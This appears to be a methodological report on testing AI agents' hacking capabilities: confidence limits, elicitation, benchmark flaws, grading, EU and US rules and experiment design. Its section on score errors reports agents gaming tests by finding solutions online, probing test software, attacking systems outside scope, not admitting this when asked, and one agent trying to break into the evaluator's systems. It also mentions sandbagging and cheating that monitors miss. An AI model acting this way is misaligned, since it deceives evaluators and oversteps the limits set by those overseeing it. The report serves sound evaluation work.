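Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at "The Last Ones" with 100 million tokens, but its true completion rate could still have been as high as 26%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for ten failures in ten attempts. The limit is about 5% for 60 failures in 60 attempts and 1% for 300 in 300. Even 60 failures provide limited reassurance when the attacker can work on a private copy, because an attacker with a 5% success rate who made 60 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

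More attempts don't help if something other than the model's ability caused the failures. Before testers conclude that a model can't do a task, they should be able to show that:

- a person or another agent has solved the task in the same test environment
- the agent's tools worked, for example because it solved easier tasks with them
- no refusal or filter stopped it
- extra tokens had stopped improving its results
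- several quite different scaffolds failed at about the same point.

A hint can help explain why an agent failed. Suppose the agent misses a necessary step. If it succeeds once a tester names that step, an attacker with a little knowledge could probably get it to succeed too, so reporting that it "cannot do" the task would be misleading. If it still fails after the tester supplies the step and the relevant facts, the evidence for a real limit in its ability is much stronger.

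Even then, the conclusion has to include the resources and the date. Evidence can support a claim such as "Our team couldn't get this model to do this in four weeks with 50 million tokens per attempt." The early scores on InterCode-CTF are a warning, because researchers wrongly blamed them on weak models.

### What can make a score wrong

A model may have seen a task's solution in its training data, or may find it online during the test. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, let agents search the web but removed flags and known solutions from the search results. They couldn't remove solutions from the models' training data, which many developers don't disclose. Testers can reduce this problem by using flaws that became public after a model's training, as OpenAI did for Astra, or by using private tasks. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade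 models on exclusive data in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

An agent may also reach the goal in a way the test was supposed to rule out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls this cheating, without implying that the model intends to deceive anyone. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat, unprompted, in some cyber tests. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often than weaker ones.

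AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records, and treats the rates it found as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. When asked, the agents didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. This is reassuring about cheating that people can recognise, but it can't rule out cases that both the monitor and the reviewers missed.

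Impossible tasks seem particularly dangerous. When AISI misconfigured a task so that it had no solution, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The unsolved ExploitGym tasks played a similar role in the Hugging Face intrusion. In one of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' runs, the agent scanned the local network and began probing other computers after the target machine shut down. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, and stop the agent automatically if the target becomes unreachable.

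An evaluation shouldn't count a shortcut as success at the intended task. But it should report the shortcut, since an agent that breaks into the test system has shown some hacking ability, even if not the kind the testers wanted to measure.

A benchmark's highest achievable score can be below 100% because some of its tasks are broken. Epoch AI found that the descriptions of about 5% of CyberGym's flaws aren't specific enough, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of their flaws can lead to a complete exploit in the main test. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym are 17% of all 898 tasks, but about 27% of the 584 or so that Epoch AI considers achievable. Counting only achievable tasks doesn't change the order of the models, but it leaves less room for improvement.

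Tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best systems. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

Refusals and product filters are easier to deal with if testers label every run as a success, a genuine failure, or blocked. Readers can then decide how to count the blocked runs. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is harder to handle because the run can look like a genuine failure.

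### Using partial credit to find where agents fail

Al-Kaswan and colleagues built a benchmark called DeepRed to measure progress on tasks that agents can't finish. It has ten CTF challenges, each with its own vulnerable computer. The researchers used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining administrator rights, and gave agents a point for each one they passed. They tested ten fairly cheap models three times on each challenge. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, passed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the worst passed 5%. No agent had completed a challenge in preliminary tests, so counting only completed challenges would have given every agent zero.

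The checkpoints and transcripts also indicate why agents failed. Some got into the computer as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without trying to become an administrator. Better planning might help them. Others repeated commands that had already failed. Most progress came in the first 20 of 60 permitted steps, so raising the step limit alone probably wouldn't have helped much in this scaffold. These models were much less capable than the leading ones of 2026, and stronger models may rarely fail in these ways.

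Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that people took up to an hour per run to decide which checkpoints an agent had passed, even after practice. The human graders agreed well with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then had one language model summarise each run and another grade the summary. The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human graders, nearly as high as the humans reached with each other. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the human graders was worse than chance for all four grading models. Testers need to check an automatic grader against human graders before using it, including any step that summarises the run.

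Each DeepRed challenge had only one known route. In tasks where an agent can find another route, as Opus 4.5 did in Mamun and colleagues' experiment, completion by any permitted route should earn full credit.

### What official guidance requires

Developers of the most advanced models can comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says risk assessments should include the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as developers can foresee them.

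An appendix reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires tests to have internal validity (the result reflects what the test set out to measure), external validity (the result also applies outside the test) and reproducibility. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and match both what relevant attackers could do and how people will use the model in ordinary products. One configuration will rarely match both, so a developer will usually need two.

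The appendix also says that testers should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length of time for most tests. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they already know to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep private tasks confidential.

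These are good rules, but they don't set a number of attempts, a token budget or a way to choose a scaffold. Fixed numbers would soon be out of date. Requiring testers to publish the numbers they chose would avoid that problem.

The US approach is much less open. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its deadline but didn't publish the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Later that month,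 the NSA's deputy director wouldn't name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, since publishing them could put them into training data or help attackers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the thresholds could still be public. Export rules for encryption, for example, have long used published limits while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The basic protocol could be public too. Attackers would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts or the token budget, but outsiders need both to interpret a statement that a model has passed.

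The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations and that companies provide versions with reduced safeguards. Providing these versions matches the EU's rule on access, but it doesn't show how CAISI chooses its scaffolds and budgets.

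### What developers disclose

Developers' system cards and reports contain some of this information, but its form varies from test to test. For example, according to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI runs each CTF task 16 times and reports pass@12, but it reports pass@16 on its simulated networks and the average success rate of a single attempt on CVE-Bench. If an agent succeeded in one of 16 runs, it would score 75% under the first rule, 100% under the second and 6% under the third. None of these rules is wrong, but a reader who compares the three scores directly could badly misjudge the model.

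OpenAI also describes its CTF score as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one run. This may mean that OpenAI ran several sets and kept the most successful, which would make the score higher than an ordinary pass@12.

| | What the EU code requires | Examples of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely attackers and expected use | Meta named the two shells it gave its coding model. Irregular used the best scaffold for each GPT-5.6 Sol result. |
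| Attempts | Reproducible results, but no set number | OpenAI uses three rules for three tests. Anthropic reported pass@8 on a test with smart contracts, which are programs that handle cryptocurrency. |
| Budget | Enough computing power for long runs and reruns | AISI, an outside tester, gives its token limits. |
| Safeguards | Access to the version with the fewest safeguards | Irregular left out OpenAI's product safeguards. OpenAI named the restricted access it used for Astra on newer flaws. |

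Usable details about budgets are often harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' disclosures with the EU code, lists "flexible token constraints" as one example from cyber tests. That phrase alone doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

Epoch AI could have avoided much of the checking for its review if each score had come with a few lines about how the testers obtained it. It had to ask Irregular whether different companies' CyScenarioBench scores were comparable, which they were. It also included results from XBOW's private web-hacking test, although XBOW's public chart showed only the odds of success and Epoch AI couldn't confirm any further details.

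### An example with 1,920 runs

Suppose testers want to know how much a new model improves exploit development, and whether the answer depends on the rest of the configuration. They could vary four things:

| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Last year's | New |
| Scaffold | A plain loop with a shell | A widely used coding scaffold with security tools |
| Human help | Goal and target only | Also an expert's written plan for each task |
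| Token budget | 5 million | 50 million |

A full factorial design has 16 configurations. With 40 private tasks and three attempts at each, that makes 16 × 40 × 3 = 1,920 runs, each on a fresh copy of the target. The written plan gives every configuration the same help, which a live expert couldn't do over hundreds of runs, but it can't adapt when an agent gets stuck.

The runs would cost about $11,500, using AISI's average of $10 for a run with 50 million tokens and assuming $2 for one with 5 million. People's time may well cost more. If half the runs succeed and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each success for cheating, the review would take 160 hours. The testers can save money by doing only the 50-million-token runs and recording whether each agent had succeeded by 5 million tokens. This halves the number of runs, but it works only if the agents don't know their limit and the limit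 doesn't change how the scaffold behaves.

The margin of error for the difference between the models is roughly

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2p(1-p)/r}{T}}$$

where *T* is the number of tasks, *r* is the number of runs per task with each model, *p* is the typical success rate and *τ* is how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task. Let *p* be 50% and *τ* be 20 percentage points. Averaged over all configurations, each model has 24 runs per task, and the margin is about 8 points. In a single pair of configurations, such as the two models in the plain scaffold with no plan and the small budget, each has only three runs per task, and the margin is about 14 points.

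However many times the testers repeated the same 40 tasks, the first margin would not fall below about 6 points, because 40 tasks are a small sample. With the same 1,920 runs, they could also reduce the margin to about 6 points by trying 120 tasks once each, but finding 120 private tasks that work is difficult.

The testers should name their main comparison before they start. Four factors produce 15 main effects and interactions. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

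| Result | What the testers could conclude |
|---|---|
| The new model leads by about 20 points on average and in every pair of configurations | The model improves results in all these settings. The improvement might be smaller in a third scaffold. |
| It leads by 30 points in the better scaffold and by 2 in the plain one | The gain depends on the scaffold, so a single average would mislead most users. |
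| The old model with 50 million tokens does about as well as the new one with 5 million | On these tasks, the new model may mainly save tokens. Whether it saves money depends on the prices. |
| With the expert's plan, the old model catches up | The new model's advantage is probably in planning, and experts would gain less from it than novices. |
| The new model leads by 3 points on average | The true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to 11 points. This doesn't show that the models are equal. |
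| Both models almost always fail | The testers should check the tasks and tools, then use partial credit or easier tasks before drawing conclusions about skill. |

None of these results would measure uplift, because nobody attempts the tasks without AI. They also wouldn't show whether the agents could avoid detection on a defended network.

### Questions for any published claim

| Item | What a claim should include | If it is missing |
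|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting and date | The result may belong to a different version from the one people can use |
| Scaffold and tools | Name, version, prompts, memory and installed programs | Credit the whole system, not the model alone |
| Information | What the agent knew about the target, the flaw and the fix | Don't assume it found the flaw itself |
| Human help | Every hint, correction and restart, and who chose the target | Don't call the result autonomous |
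| Budget | Tokens, time and cost per attempt, including failures | A failure may mean only that the run ended too early |
| Attempts | Number of runs and successes, and the rule for scoring them | Don't read the score as the chance of success in one attempt |
| Elicitation | What the testers tried, on which tasks, and why they stopped | Treat a low score as a lower bound, and a high one with caution if they tuned on the test tasks |
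| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and how many runs they blocked | The result may not apply to ordinary users, or may understate the model's skill |
| Target | Whether it was real, which defences were on and whether anyone was watching | Don't apply the result to a defended network |
| Validity checks | Evidence that tasks were solvable and unfamiliar, and how testers looked for cheating | A surprising success or failure needs an independent check |
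| Grading | Who or what judged success, and how often the judge was wrong | Ask for a working demonstration or a human review |
| Comparison | The same test with an older model, another scaffold or people without AI | The result shows what happened, but not what the model added |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error, and the number of tasks as well as runs | Ignore small differences |
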